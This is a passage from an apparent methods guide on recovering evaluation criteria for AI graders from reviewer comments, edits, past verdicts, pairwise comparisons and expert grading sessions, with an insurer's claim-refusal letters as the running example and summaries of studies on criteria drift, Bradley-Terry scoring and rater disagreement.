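The average also makes the method look more effective than it is. In the other seven tasks, a model wrote the comments from an existing rubric, so they reflected a well-defined set of criteria that the method could recover. Six of these tasks, all from the ExpertLongBench benchmark, account for about 90% of the total gain. For the research proposals, the gain of 0.42 is smaller than the standard deviation between runs without a rubric (0.57). That task also used one reviewer's comments on 12 proposals, only three of which were in the test set. The essay comments were feedback for language learners, and the model could already predict them well, presumably because it had learned the usual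 rules of grammar and style.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the rubrics, predicted the comments and scored the predictions, so it may have scored its own work too favorably. Yoshida and colleagues repeated three tasks with DeepSeek v4 Pro and GPT-5.4 doing the writing. Learned rubrics still helped, which makes it less likely that favoritism explains the benefit, but Gemini was still the judge. The researchers acknowledge that its scores still need to be checked against human judgment.

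The proposal rubric did become more useful to read. It grew from five criteria to nine, with new ones on misplaced content, unclear wording, literature reviews that only list papers, and things worth praising. But some comments don't fit any criterion. One student wrote that a medical model's need for computing power might limit its use in clinics. The reviewer replied that the power was needed for training, not deployment, and that this could even be an advantage. The predicted comment praised the student for acknowledging the constraint, and the judge gave the prediction 3 out of 10. The reviewer was using knowledge of the subject, which a longer list of norms would not have supplied.

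### What happens to learned rules at work

*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka et al., 2026) follows such rules after GA technologies, a Japanese company, began to use them. The researchers work at or with the company, whose Kleene system turns reviewers' comments on code into rules and applies them to later changes. Before writing a rule, Kleene has a model review the original change up to three times without seeing the human comment. If the model makes the same point, the company doesn't need a rule. In 974 recorded tests, the model missed the reviewer's point 627 times (64%). The insurer could use the same filter to keep its rubric short, since criteria are only worth maintaining if they change what the evaluator does.

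Over 65 days, 464 rules had at least one opportunity to apply. Kleene cited 259 of them in a comment, and 94 led to a recorded change in the code. A rule that Kleene never cited may still be useful in rare situations. Citation doesn't prove that a rule is valuable either, since 45 of 79 sampled comments that named a rule requested no change.

The rules also contained much that no reviewer had written, which is more worrying for anyone recovering a norm. Asada and colleagues traced 56 clauses, from 12 rules, that later comments had relied on. Only two were explicit in the original discussion. Another 38 added conditions to something a reviewer had said, and 16 had no source that the researchers could find. In one case, a reviewer had suggested setting a minimum and maximum for the number of IDs in a request. The rule kept this and added the reason that, without a limit, each extra item means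 more queries, loops and external calls. Two months later, Kleene cited the rule to object to an error notification inside a loop. The objection may have been sound, and the log records a fix, but the reviewer had only asked for limits on the number of IDs.

A model that writes criteria from comments will usually supply reasons, because reasons help a rule generalize. The company should therefore store the source comments with each criterion and ask a norm holder to approve anything the model added. The original comments may be nearly as useful to the evaluator as the rule. In ten constructed cases that each had a problem to report, a model given the rule caught all ten and a model given only the unedited discussion caught eight, though ten cases are too few to establish a difference.

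### Learning from edits

Editors make edits as part of their normal work, and each edit shows which version they preferred but not why. An editor who changes "We regret to inform you" to "I'm sorry to tell you" may dislike the formality, the plural "we" or the cliché.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes an early approach to recovering criteria from edits. Its framework, PRELUDE, measures how much a user edits a model's drafts, with the aim of reducing that editing. Its algorithm, CIPHER, prompts a model to describe in words the preference that best explains an edit. It stores the description, and for a new document it retrieves the descriptions from the most similar earlier documents. CIPHER cut editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. GPT-4 simulated the user in these tests, with fixed preferences such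 as bullet points for encyclopedia articles and an informal tone for emails to friends.

Those tastes varied by type of document, but two simpler methods inferred one general preference from edits to all types. On summaries, both methods led to more editing than no learning at all. If the insurer pooled its edits to refusal letters, marketing emails and regulatory filings, it could easily get a rubric that suits none of them.

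Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, object that the first draft influences the user's edited version. Their method, PROSE, learns from texts that the user wrote independently. A model writes its own version, compares it with the user's and revises its description of the user's preferences, up to five times. It then checks each part of the description against several samples and drops parts that fit only one, such as "include personal details about characters". On a scale from knowing nothing about the user to knowing the true preferences, PROSE scored 33 percentage points higher than CIPHER, though the check against several samples contributed less than two of those points.

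On average across four models, giving the model the user's texts as examples worked better than giving it PROSE's description, and giving it both worked best. GPT-4o again simulated the user, but 16 people who compared outputs also preferred the combination. This supports keeping real examples next to written criteria, even when the criteria seem clear.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, train models directly on edits without writing a rubric, but they distinguish three ways of reading an edit that also matter for rubrics. The edited text can be treated as an example to imitate, as evidence that the new version is better than the old one, or as a measure of how much was wrong with the draft. Treating it as evidence of improvement is the safest, because users may fix a draft only partly. For example, an editor short of time may fix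 the opening of a letter but leave a dull ending that is a poor example of the company's style.

Real users are much harder to learn from than simulated ones. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested two simplified methods of learning from both kinds of user. One gave the model up to five previous edits as examples, and the other kept a running list of inferred preferences. With GPT-4o as the user, both methods needed only one edit to beat a model that learned nothing. Then 30 people each revised ten summaries for children or busy managers. The examples brought no significant improvement. Scores improved with the running list, but all eight people in that group seemed to be only cutting sentences, and Gröner and Chiou concluded that neither method had helped.

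The experiment was small and excluded more than half of the people who finished it, so it doesn't prove that edits are useless. It suggests that results with simulated users are too optimistic, because GPT-4o's edits were more extreme and more consistent than people's. It also produced a criterion that was too vague to use. The model correctly inferred that a user had "shortened the summary significantly", but it didn't record any lengths, and later summaries were no shorter. A limit of 90 words would have been specific enough to follow.

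### Finding reasons for past verdicts

Records often contain a verdict but no reason. In 2024, Lin, Neville and colleagues published SPUR, a method for conversations between people and chatbots. According to *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025), SPUR repeatedly prompts a model to generate rubrics from conversations, then uses the rubrics to estimate whether other users were satisfied. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) includes an evaluator in the same style. Its prompt has separate lists of criteria for satisfaction and dissatisfaction, and the model reports which criteria on each list the conversation matches before it gives a verdict.

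Separate lists would suit letters too, since a letter can avoid every common fault and still be cold. But the insurer should not use customer satisfaction to decide which letters are good. People whose claims have just been denied are likely to be unhappy however well the letter is written, and a rubric learned from their reactions might simply favor approving claims. The editors' decisions are closer to the norm the company wants to recover.

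Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science and Society*, looked for reasons that reviewers had not given for their scores. They collected the scores and comments for 26,731 papers submitted to 46 academic conferences, and paired papers from the same conference with clearly different scores. A model read summaries of 50 pairs and proposed five hypotheses about why one paper had done better. It then judged, for each of 5,000 pairs, whether the higher-scoring paper was better in each of those five respects. The model next proposed five new hypotheses based on pairs that none of the earlier ones explained. After four rounds, the 20 hypotheses together explained 97% of pairs.

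Another model checked how often reviewers' written comments mentioned each point. Some of the differences were very large:

| Possible advantage of the higher-scoring paper | Pairs where the model found it | Comments that mentioned the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Connects with neighboring fields | 77% | 1% |
| Needs less background knowledge | 59% | 7% |
| Discusses social and ethical aspects | 55% | 2% |
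| Is theoretically rigorous | 18% | 57% |
| Has a simple, elegant design | 2% | 74% |

Across all 20 hypotheses, the correlation between the two columns was −0.14. What reviewers mentioned more closely matched what the model had named as marks of a good paper before it saw any papers (0.49). Praise and criticism in the comments explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Bao and colleagues conclude that reviewers talk about rigor but quietly reward papers that have a good story and are well situated in the literature.

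The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. A low figure in the first column may mean that the paired papers were equally rigorous, or that the model could not judge rigor from a summary. Showing that reviewers reward a quality would also require knowing how often the lower-scoring paper had more of it. The 97% is weak evidence too, because 20 hypotheses with success rates like these would cover nearly every pair even if each fitted at random. The 6% may be low partly because the coding reduced each remark to praise, criticism or no mention, which lost the difference between a quibble and a fatal flaw.

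The method is still useful for finding questions to ask editors. If a model shows that the letters editors approved tend to name a contact, the analyst can show an editor two versions of a letter that differ only in whether they name one, and ask which she would send.

### What the records leave out

People comment on what is easy to name. Marking a misplaced comma takes two seconds, but explaining why a letter feels cold might take ten minutes, so an editor may correct the comma and reject the letter without saying why. A rubric that weights criteria by the number of comments would greatly overemphasize commas. Comparing the comments with the editors' decisions is a partial check. If editors approve letters with comma corrections as often as letters without them, commas are not a reason for rejection.

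A lack of edits is even harder to interpret. When a user changes little or nothing, CIPHER records that it inferred the user's preference correctly. Gröner and Chiou excluded 16 people who left the first summary unchanged, assuming they weren't taking the task seriously. Both readings are plausible, and an edit log can't show which is right. Reviewers can also leave a bad letter unmarked because they are tired, on a deadline or inclined to trust a particular writer.

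Researchers have mostly avoided this problem. Yoshida and colleagues tell the model which passages the reviewer commented on, so their scores cannot show whether it would object to passages the reviewer was happy with. Kleene checks that a new rule produces a comment where it should, but never whether it also produces one where it shouldn't. An evaluator built either way may find fault everywhere. The company needs some letters that an editor has reread without time pressure and found acceptable.

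Past decisions also reflect the biases of the people who made them. Bao and colleagues say that an employer may silently reject candidates for a perceived lack of "cultural fit", and that university admissions readers may mark down a writing style common among certain ethnic or linguistic groups. They cite earlier research for this and did not test it on their own data. At the insurer, editors might have corrected one handler's letters more heavily because English is her second language. A model could then learn to penalize her harmless turns of phrase in everyone's letters.

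Better prediction doesn't remove a bias like this, because a biased rubric will predict biased decisions very well. The refinement prompt in *Feedback-to-Rubrics* instructs the model to treat the comments as behavior to imitate, not as a standard to improve. That instruction is right for finding out what reviewers do, but it doesn't settle whether they should keep doing it. Bao and colleagues argue that writing hidden rules down at least allows people to challenge them, but someone has to read the learned rubric and reject biased criteria before an evaluator applies it to thousands of letters.

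### Selecting and splitting the records

For one type of document, the following precautions deal with most of these problems:

1. Collect the versions before and after review, the comments, the final decision, the reviewer's name and the date. Tell reviewers how the company will use them.
2. Include approved, rejected and untouched pieces. A collection that contains only criticized work cannot show where criticism should stop.
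3. Separate corrections of fact from matters of judgment. "The policy number is wrong" calls for a check against the file and reveals little about style.
4. Limit how much any one reviewer contributes, and keep the names attached so that a personal habit does not pass for a company norm.
5. Leave out periods when the standard was different, such as the months before a change in the complaints rules.
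6. Split by document and never by comment. All drafts of a letter belong in the same set, as do letters from the same template. Otherwise the model can score well by remembering.
7. Put the most recent documents in the test set, since the evaluator will be judging future work.
8. Have a norm holder judge the test documents again without seeing the old comments or decisions. Disagreements with the record show how reliable it was.
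9. Run the evaluator on the validation documents without a rubric, and set aside the problems that it already catches.
10. Compare rejection rates across writers and groups of customers, and look for criteria that would explain any difference.
11. Use the test set once, after choosing the final rubric.

No study has established how many comments are enough. The training sets in *Feedback-to-Rubrics* contained 64 to 329 comments, and larger sets did not reliably produce larger gains. Variety probably matters more than volume, because many comments on the same problem, such as missing commas, yield only one criterion.

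## Having people grade and compare examples

An archive holds only the cases that came up, and often only the faults that somebody had time to mention. The insurer can instead choose the letters itself and ask its editors to judge them. The editors can grade each letter alone or pick the better of two, and the analyst then looks for criteria that would explain their answers. This method, a form of preference elicitation, suits norms that people can apply but not define. However, judging examples can change the standard that the analyst is trying to record.

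### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this change "criteria drift". They noticed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a language model's output. GPT-4 suggests criteria, the user edits them, and GPT-4 then writes several versions of a check for each one, either as code or as a prompt for an AI evaluator. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the version that agrees best with those marks, measured by how many bad outputs it catches and how many good ones it wrongly fails.

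Nine practitioners who had built products with language models tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The assigned task required GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence, without listing hashtags. Most participants started from GPT-4's suggested criteria, and two graded some outputs first.

Participants' criteria drifted in two ways. They added criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants began by failing every output that listed anything other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they only wanted most of the entities to be proper nouns. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Participants also disagreed about hashtags. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the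 model to leave Nike out, while another only wanted it to drop the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which just looked for the # character.

Adding a criterion does little harm as long as someone rechecks the earlier grades. Relaxing a criterion needs more care. If an editor stops objecting to jargon because every draft letter contains some, the rubric will describe what the model can manage instead of what the company wants. The analyst can ask the editor whether she would accept the same letter from a new colleague.

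Grades also became less reliable as the criteria changed. One participant twice gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades. A gold set made that way would preserve a standard its author had already given up. Shankar and colleagues asked participants whether the checks matched their grades. The answers ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale and averaged 3.8, largely because many participants were still unsure of their own criteria.

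Shankar and colleagues doubt that the participants' criteria would have settled with more time. They compare the participants to teachers, who often revise a rubric as they mark, and to judges, whose standards develop with each new case. But nobody in the study graded for long enough to test this, and the participants were new to the task. An editor who has read refusal letters for twenty years may change their criteria less.

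### Discovery or reaction

People can also fit criteria too closely to the samples. Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *EvalAssist*, asked 15 IBM employees to write criteria for an AI evaluator and revise them until they were satisfied. The participants ran 131 evaluations, judging article summaries, the inclusiveness of emails about an office party, and a chatbot's answers to questions about company policy. When they scored outputs one at a time, their most common revision (37%) was to make a definition more specific. That often helps, but one criterion for a good summary required it to describe a dress worn by Vivien Leigh, with the price and date, which suits only a single article about an auction. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing people outputs from varied cases, so that they notice when a criterion fits only one.

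Some participants changed their own verdicts after reading the evaluator's explanations. One said the AI judge was "more accurate than me on my own faithfulness metric". That may be true, since an explanation can point out an error the reader missed. But when people adopt the evaluator's verdicts, agreement rises even though the evaluator hasn't improved. Editors should record their verdicts before they see the model's.

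In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) collected evaluation criteria from five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay people who had used services like theirs, and five language models. Each wrote criteria after reading a request to an AI system, such as a question about breakfast cereals, and then revised them after reading three answers to it.

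Before seeing the answers, the dietitians set precise limits, such as less than 20% of the recommended daily value for added sugar. Lay people cared more about plain language and layout, and the models mostly repeated what the request asked for. After seeing the answers, the dietitians wrote an average of 4.2 criteria about whether an answer was understandable, a subject they had not raised before. After one answer recommended potentially harmful diets, a dietitian added a rule against paleo diets and carb cycling.

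The groups' criteria also became more alike, because all of them began to describe features of the answers they were reading. For instance, after reading an answer that opened by calling a cereal a poor choice, a dietitian required every answer to state its verdict right away. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is genuine criteria drift or overfitting, which in machine learning means fitting the training examples so closely that a model does badly on new ones. Their experiment can't settle this, because everyone working on a request read the same three answers. If half of the participants had read different answers, criteria that appeared in only one half would have been suspect.

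The answers seem to have revealed the rule against harmful diets, because a dietitian would presumably have objected to them all along. It is harder to tell whether the answers revealed or created the rule about opening with the verdict. The dietitian may not have had a standard for openings beforehand, and psychologists have found reasons to doubt the assumption that such standards already exist.

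In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with almost the same average payoff. One bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. In one experiment, 73% of participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. People seem to pay more attention to the odds when choosing and to the amounts when pricing. Lichtenstein and Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, so their answer depends partly on how the question is asked.

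People's judgments also change depending on whether they see items alone or side by side. In the 1990s, Christopher Hsee, another psychologist, asked people what they would pay for a used music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, but people who saw both offered more for the larger one. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they have something to compare it with. Likewise, an editor may pass a letter with three apologies, then reject it when she sees it beside a letter with one.

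So the analyst may never learn whether a criterion existed before the grading session. The insurer doesn't need to know, as long as the editor still endorses the criterion on another day, with other letters, and when she reads letters as customers do. Customers receive only one letter, so a difference that shows up only in comparison may matter less than it seems.

The analyst can test each change for stability:

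| Change during grading | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A new criterion | The letter must not blame the customer | See whether she applies it to a different set of letters |
| A relaxed criterion | "No jargon" becomes "not much jargon" | Ask whether she would accept the letter from a new colleague |
| A criterion tied to one case | The letter must mention the burst pipe | Apply it to a claim for theft |
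| A verdict that moves toward the model's | She passes a letter after reading the model's reasons | Give her a similar letter without the model's verdict |

Szymanski and colleagues recommend asking experts for criteria before showing them any output, and consulting them again afterwards if the budget allows. They haven't tested whether this produces a better evaluator, but it costs little and leaves a record of the experts' initial criteria.

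### Comparing two drafts

In comparative judgment, the editor only has to say which of two letters is better. She doesn't need a scale or a definition of quality, and she can notice differences too small to affect a grade. In the EvalAssist study, seven of the 15 participants preferred scoring outputs one at a time, four preferred comparison, and four thought it depended on the task. People who liked comparison found it easier when "good" was hard to define. One who preferred scoring pointed out that the best output in a set can still be bad.

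The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each draft a score, s, and assumes that the chance of someone preferring draft A to draft B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

If p is that probability, the difference works out as

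s_A − s_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose editors prefer draft A to draft B 75% of the time. Then A leads B by ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. An even split would give a lead of zero. If editors also prefer B to a third draft, C, 75% of the time, A leads C by 2.20, and the model predicts that they would choose A over C 90% of the time.

This means the editors can skip most of the 435 possible pairs of thirty letters, as long as a chain of comparisons connects every letter to every other. The prediction also helps check whether a single score describes their taste. If they prefer A to C only 60% of the time, the score does not describe it very well. They may have judged some pairs by warmth and others by clarity.

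Scores based on only a few choices are very uncertain. If A wins 15 of 20 independent comparisons, the 95% interval for its lead runs from about 0.1 to 2.1. A letter that wins every comparison would have an infinite score, so software normally adds an assumption that pulls extreme scores toward the average. A's 75% win rate could mean that one editor wavers or that three out of four editors always choose A. These call for different responses, so it's important to record who made each choice.

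The analyst also can't tell from the scores which letters are acceptable, because adding five points to every letter's score would leave all the predictions unchanged. To set a pass mark, the analyst can include a few letters that the editors agree are barely good enough to send, and see which others score above them.

### Inferring criteria from judgments

An analyst can use policy capturing, a method from research on judgment, to look for features of the letters that explain how the scores rank them. The analyst records several features of each letter, then uses regression to find the weights on those features that best reproduce the editor's ratings. Policy capturing resembles the repertory grid, but it estimates the contribution of several features at once.

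Suppose an editor rates eight letters from 1 to 10. The analyst has written them so that every combination of three features occurs once:

| Letter | Decision in first paragraph | Names a contact | Under 200 words | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | 2 |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | 3 |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | 4 |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | 6 |
| 6 | Yes | No | Yes | 6 |
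| 7 | Yes | Yes | No | 8 |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |

If each "yes" counts as 1 and each "no" as 0, the regression gives

rating = 2 + 4 × (early decision) + 2 × (contact) + 0.5 × (short)

This formula comes within half a point of every rating. The editor cares most about finding the decision early, and hardly at all about length. The low weight on length may surprise her. In a review of such studies, also from 1971, Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that people tend to overestimate the weight they give to minor features.

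Real letters rarely come in such neat combinations. Suppose the archive contains only letters 1, 3, 6 and 8. Every letter in this set with an early decision is also short, so the regression cannot separate the two features. It can only estimate their combined effect, which is 4.5 points. A formula that gives all 4.5 points to brevity would fit these four letters just as well, but it would predict a rating of about 6 for letter 2, which the editor rated 3. An evaluator using that formula would reward short letters that state the decision late.

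The analyst needs letters that separate the features, such as a long one that states the decision at once, and may have to write them, since more letters of the same kind wouldn't help. Even then, the real cause can be a feature that nobody recorded. A common rule of thumb is to have at least five to ten cases per feature, which limits how many features an afternoon's grading can support. A formula that adds up points also cannot represent a blocker, such as citing the wrong clause.

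Language models can now help find the features. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders, a type of neural network that breaks a text's numerical representation into a small number of active features. In each of seven datasets of human feedback, they identified a few features that people could interpret. In an earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, five to ten plain-language concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. One concept was whether a response had several paragraphs with headers. If editors' choices follow the same pattern, a short rubric could account for most of them. It could still miss a rare but serious fault, because such a fault affects few choices.

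Movva and colleagues also distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that people express in it. If every letter in the sample names a contact, the editors' choices cannot show whether they care about contacts. The analyst should check that a feature varied in the sample before concluding that it doesn't matter.

### Turning choices into written principles

Regression produces weights, but an AI evaluator can use criteria in words. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, developed a method that goes directly from choices to written principles. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses it to judge responses. The inverse method starts with the judgments and looks for a constitution that would reproduce them:

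1. A model reads each pair of texts and the choice somebody made, and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The method groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A model applies each remaining principle to the pairs. It reports which text the principle favors, or that the principle isn't relevant.
5. The method drops principles that predict badly or apply to less than 10% of the pairs, and ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions.

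A model then uses the final list to predict choices it has not seen. When Findeis and colleagues removed the testing and filtering steps, performance fell on every dataset they tried, which suggests that a model's first explanation of a choice is of little use on its own.

In one experiment, the researchers used 65 human choices from AlpacaEval, a set of comparisons between AI responses, to write the constitution's principles, and another 65 to test them. The constitution made little difference, because GPT-4o's judgments already matched most of the human choices. The researchers then reversed every choice, so that the worse response counted as better. GPT-4o's judgments matched only 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution, but 66% with one. Using about five times as much data, with 324 choices in each set, brought no improvement: the figures were 34% and 61%. The method can therefore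 recover a standard that conflicts with the model's default judgments. A house style is a harder case, though, because it is seldom the opposite of ordinary good writing.

The method also produced three principles for each of two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, using only 9 choices from one user and 12 from the other. Each user's principles improved predictions of that user's choices but not of the other's. However, the researchers tested the principles on the same choices used to produce them, so the result shows that the principles summarized those choices but doesn't show whether they would predict new ones.

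Findeis and colleagues stress that their principles correlate with the annotators' choices but don't show what caused them. Some AlpacaEval constitutions favored verbose or redundant responses, although the annotators probably weren't consciously following that rule. Quite different constitutions may also fit the same choices equally well. The four letters raised the same problem, but a well-written sentence can seem more convincing than a regression weight. An editor should see each principle beside the choices it fits and those it gets wrong.

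*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) found that even a good list of principles leaves much undecided. The study tested six models on three datasets and applied the same principles in two ways. In one, a model read the whole list and chose a response. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority won. The two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs. Models also interpreted the same principle differently. When two models agreed that a principle applied, they favored the same response about 72% of the time, compared with about 80% when one model repeated the task.

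Clifford and colleagues then improved the principles with their own version, ICAI+, which discards weak candidates early and has a model rewrite mediocre ones using cases where they succeed and fail. Agreement between the two procedures rose to 78%. Majority voting matched people's choices 64.6% of the time, up from 60.7%, while the model reading the list improved only from 64.5% to 65.5%. Both scores are modest, since guessing would score 50%, but the choices came from large and varied groups of people who would not all have agreed with one another.

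The insurer can use this result to test its draft criteria. It applies them both ways and shows the editors the letters where the outcomes differ. Those letters are likely to reveal a vague criterion or a conflict that the list does not settle.

### Choosing the next question

Editors' time is limited, so the analyst should avoid asking about letters whose verdict is easy to predict. Active learning is a family of methods for choosing the question whose answer will reduce uncertainty most.

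Suppose an editor rejects a letter that begins, "Policy 4471: we have declined your claim for $900." The analyst has four equally likely explanations. She may object to the policy number, to any number, to the word "declined" or to the missing greeting. The next letter could begin, "Dear Mrs. Hall, we have declined your claim for $900." Two of the explanations predict that she will reject it, and two predict that she will accept it, so either answer rules out half of them. If x is the probability that she rejects the letter, the expected information is

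−x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x)

A letter that two of the four explanations would reject yields 1 bit of information. A letter that only one would reject yields 0.81 bits on average, and a letter that all four would reject yields none. If the editor is consistent and one of the explanations is right, two well-chosen letters are enough to identify it.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, let a language model choose the questions without any such calculation, an approach they call generative active task elicitation. GPT-4 read the conversation so far, then either invented a new case for the person to judge or asked a new yes-or-no or open question. After five minutes, it predicted the person's judgments on new cases. The study had 388 participants and covered which articles they would read, when stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable and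 which email addresses a website should accept. Instead of answering GPT-4's questions, some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences and others only labeled existing examples.

GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons of final accuracy, and in 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs in all three subjects, though the study was too small to confirm this for the moral one. People found answering questions no more demanding than writing. For email addresses, predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" but then accepted one that ended in ".edu", so seeing a concrete case revealed that the participant did not really hold the written rule.

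Li and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4's questions had changed what people wanted. On the test cases, people whom GPT-4 had questioned gave much the same answers as people who had written a paragraph. This suggests that the questions did not sway people much, but both groups may still have formed their preferences during the study, because both had just spent time thinking about the subject.

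For a house style, the most useful questions are probably cases the model invents. Current models can write convincing pairs of letters that differ in only one respect. Somebody should still check that nothing else differs, because a model that makes a letter warmer may also make it longer.

### Running the sessions

For one type of letter, each editor might work alone through the following rounds:

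| Round | Material | Editor's task | What the analyst learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A description of the letter's purpose | Write criteria from memory | Her standard before the samples can affect it |
| 2 | 20 varied letters | Pass or fail each, then explain some verdicts | Missing criteria and exceptions |
| 3 | 15 pairs that differ in one feature | Choose the better letter | Which features matter |
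| 4 | 30 new letters chosen at random | Pass or fail each | Whether the criteria still miss anything |

As in the interviews, the second round needs good, bad and disputed letters, and they should cover different kinds of claims, customers and writers. If the evaluator will judge letters written by a model, most of the samples should come from that model, because its faults may differ from those of human writers. Two editors should receive partly different sets, so that a criterion both produce is less likely to be a reaction to one letter.

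The letters for the fourth round should be chosen at random. The analyst learns more from letters chosen for their difficulty, but those give a misleading picture of how often the criteria will fail in normal use. The fourth round should also repeat about five letters from the second, in a different order and preferably a week later. If the editor reverses several of her verdicts, either her standard has changed or those letters are borderline cases. She should be free to correct the old grades.

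No study has established how many examples are enough, and the numbers in the table are only a reasonable start. One EvalGen participant thought everyone should look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria. In a separate test, Shankar and colleagues gave EvalGen 16 graded outputs for each of two tasks. For product descriptions, its checks caught 73% of the bad outputs but failed 39% of the good ones. Sixteen graded outputs may be enough to draft checks, but they are hardly enough to make those checks reliable.

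As with thinking aloud, questions about reasons should wait until after the verdict. In a 1991 experiment by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, students who analyzed why they liked or disliked strawberry jams agreed less with experts' ratings than students who just tasted them. Once the editor has graded a batch, the analyst can ask about the surprising verdicts and the ones where the editor hesitated. For a pair, it helps to ask which features decided the choice. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* describes a method that uses such answers to infer what doesn't matter. For example, someone who picks a mushroom for its color and shape may be indifferent to its weight. But the inference is a guess until a later pair tests it, because the editor may have overlooked the unmentioned feature, or both letters may have had it.

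When there are more than a few criteria, the editor should grade outputs on one criterion at a time. Several EvalGen participants asked for this because they struggled to judge an output against every criterion at once. A single thumbs down also doesn't show which criterion the output failed.

The analyst can stop when the random letters lead to no new criteria and the repeated letters get the same verdicts, though the rubric may still be incomplete. If one letter in ten needed a missing criterion, a random sample of 30 would include none of those letters about 4% of the time. If one in fifty needed it, the sample would include none more than half the time. The analyst therefore needs to search deliberately for rare but serious faults, for instance in past complaints. A new model, prompt or type of claim can produce faults that no editor has seen before, and is a good reason to repeat the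 fourth round.

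## When the people who hold the norm disagree

When the analyst compares the verdicts of several editors who judged the same letters separately, some will conflict. One editor may have misread a letter, or two may understand a criterion differently. They may also have different information or jobs, or want different things from a letter. Some conflicts need only a correction, and a company that settles them all by vote will write some mistakes into the rubric.

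### How much professionals disagree

University markers usually have written criteria, but they still judge work differently. Bloxham, den Outer and colleagues (2016), in *Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking*, used a form of repertory grid to find out what 24 experienced markers in four subjects noticed when they compared students' work. The markers differed in which criteria they used, how they ranked them and how they scored work against them. Bloxham and colleagues concluded that discussing standards may bring markers closer together, but some variation is inevitable.

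The largest body of data comes from medicine. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well AI models answer health questions. HealthBench also has 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a response met one of these 34 criteria. Physicians judging the same response on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Usually only two physicians judged each case, so a larger panel would have disagreed more often.

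Few of these splits came from differences between strict and lenient doctors. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case, including how a particular physician reacted to it. Removing the verdicts of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. So a company may not be able to solve this problem by finding one harsh editor.

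Physicians also differ in how much of a rubric they would change. For *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026), four physicians corrected AI-written rubrics for hospital cases and then used them to grade an AI model's answers. Two orthopedic surgeons worked on spine cases and two family physicians on cases involving obesity. One surgeon changed 33 criteria and added 30 over 52 cases. The other changed five, added none and marked 51 as irrelevant. Neither family physician changed or added any, which may be partly because the rubrics for the obesity cases were better. But the two surgeons also differed from each other, which suggests that people interpret the request to correct a rubric differently. An expert who changes nothing may be satisfied with the rubric, or may prefer to express doubts through the grades.

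Once the physicians had settled on criteria, they agreed fairly well on whether an answer met them, with a kappa of 0.75 for the surgeons and 0.66 for the family physicians. When they chose the better of two whole answers, kappa was close to zero in both specialties. The surgeons' score is misleading, because they agreed 78% of the time and kappa was low because they nearly always preferred the same model. The family physicians agreed only 47% of the time. So people can agree about the parts of an answer and still disagree about the whole, perhaps because they weigh the parts differently.

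### Finding the cause

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | The same editor judges the same letter again later | She changes her verdict |
| An ambiguous criterion | Reword the criterion and try it on new letters | Agreement rises |
| Different roles or information | Give everyone the same file and the same job to do | The verdicts converge |
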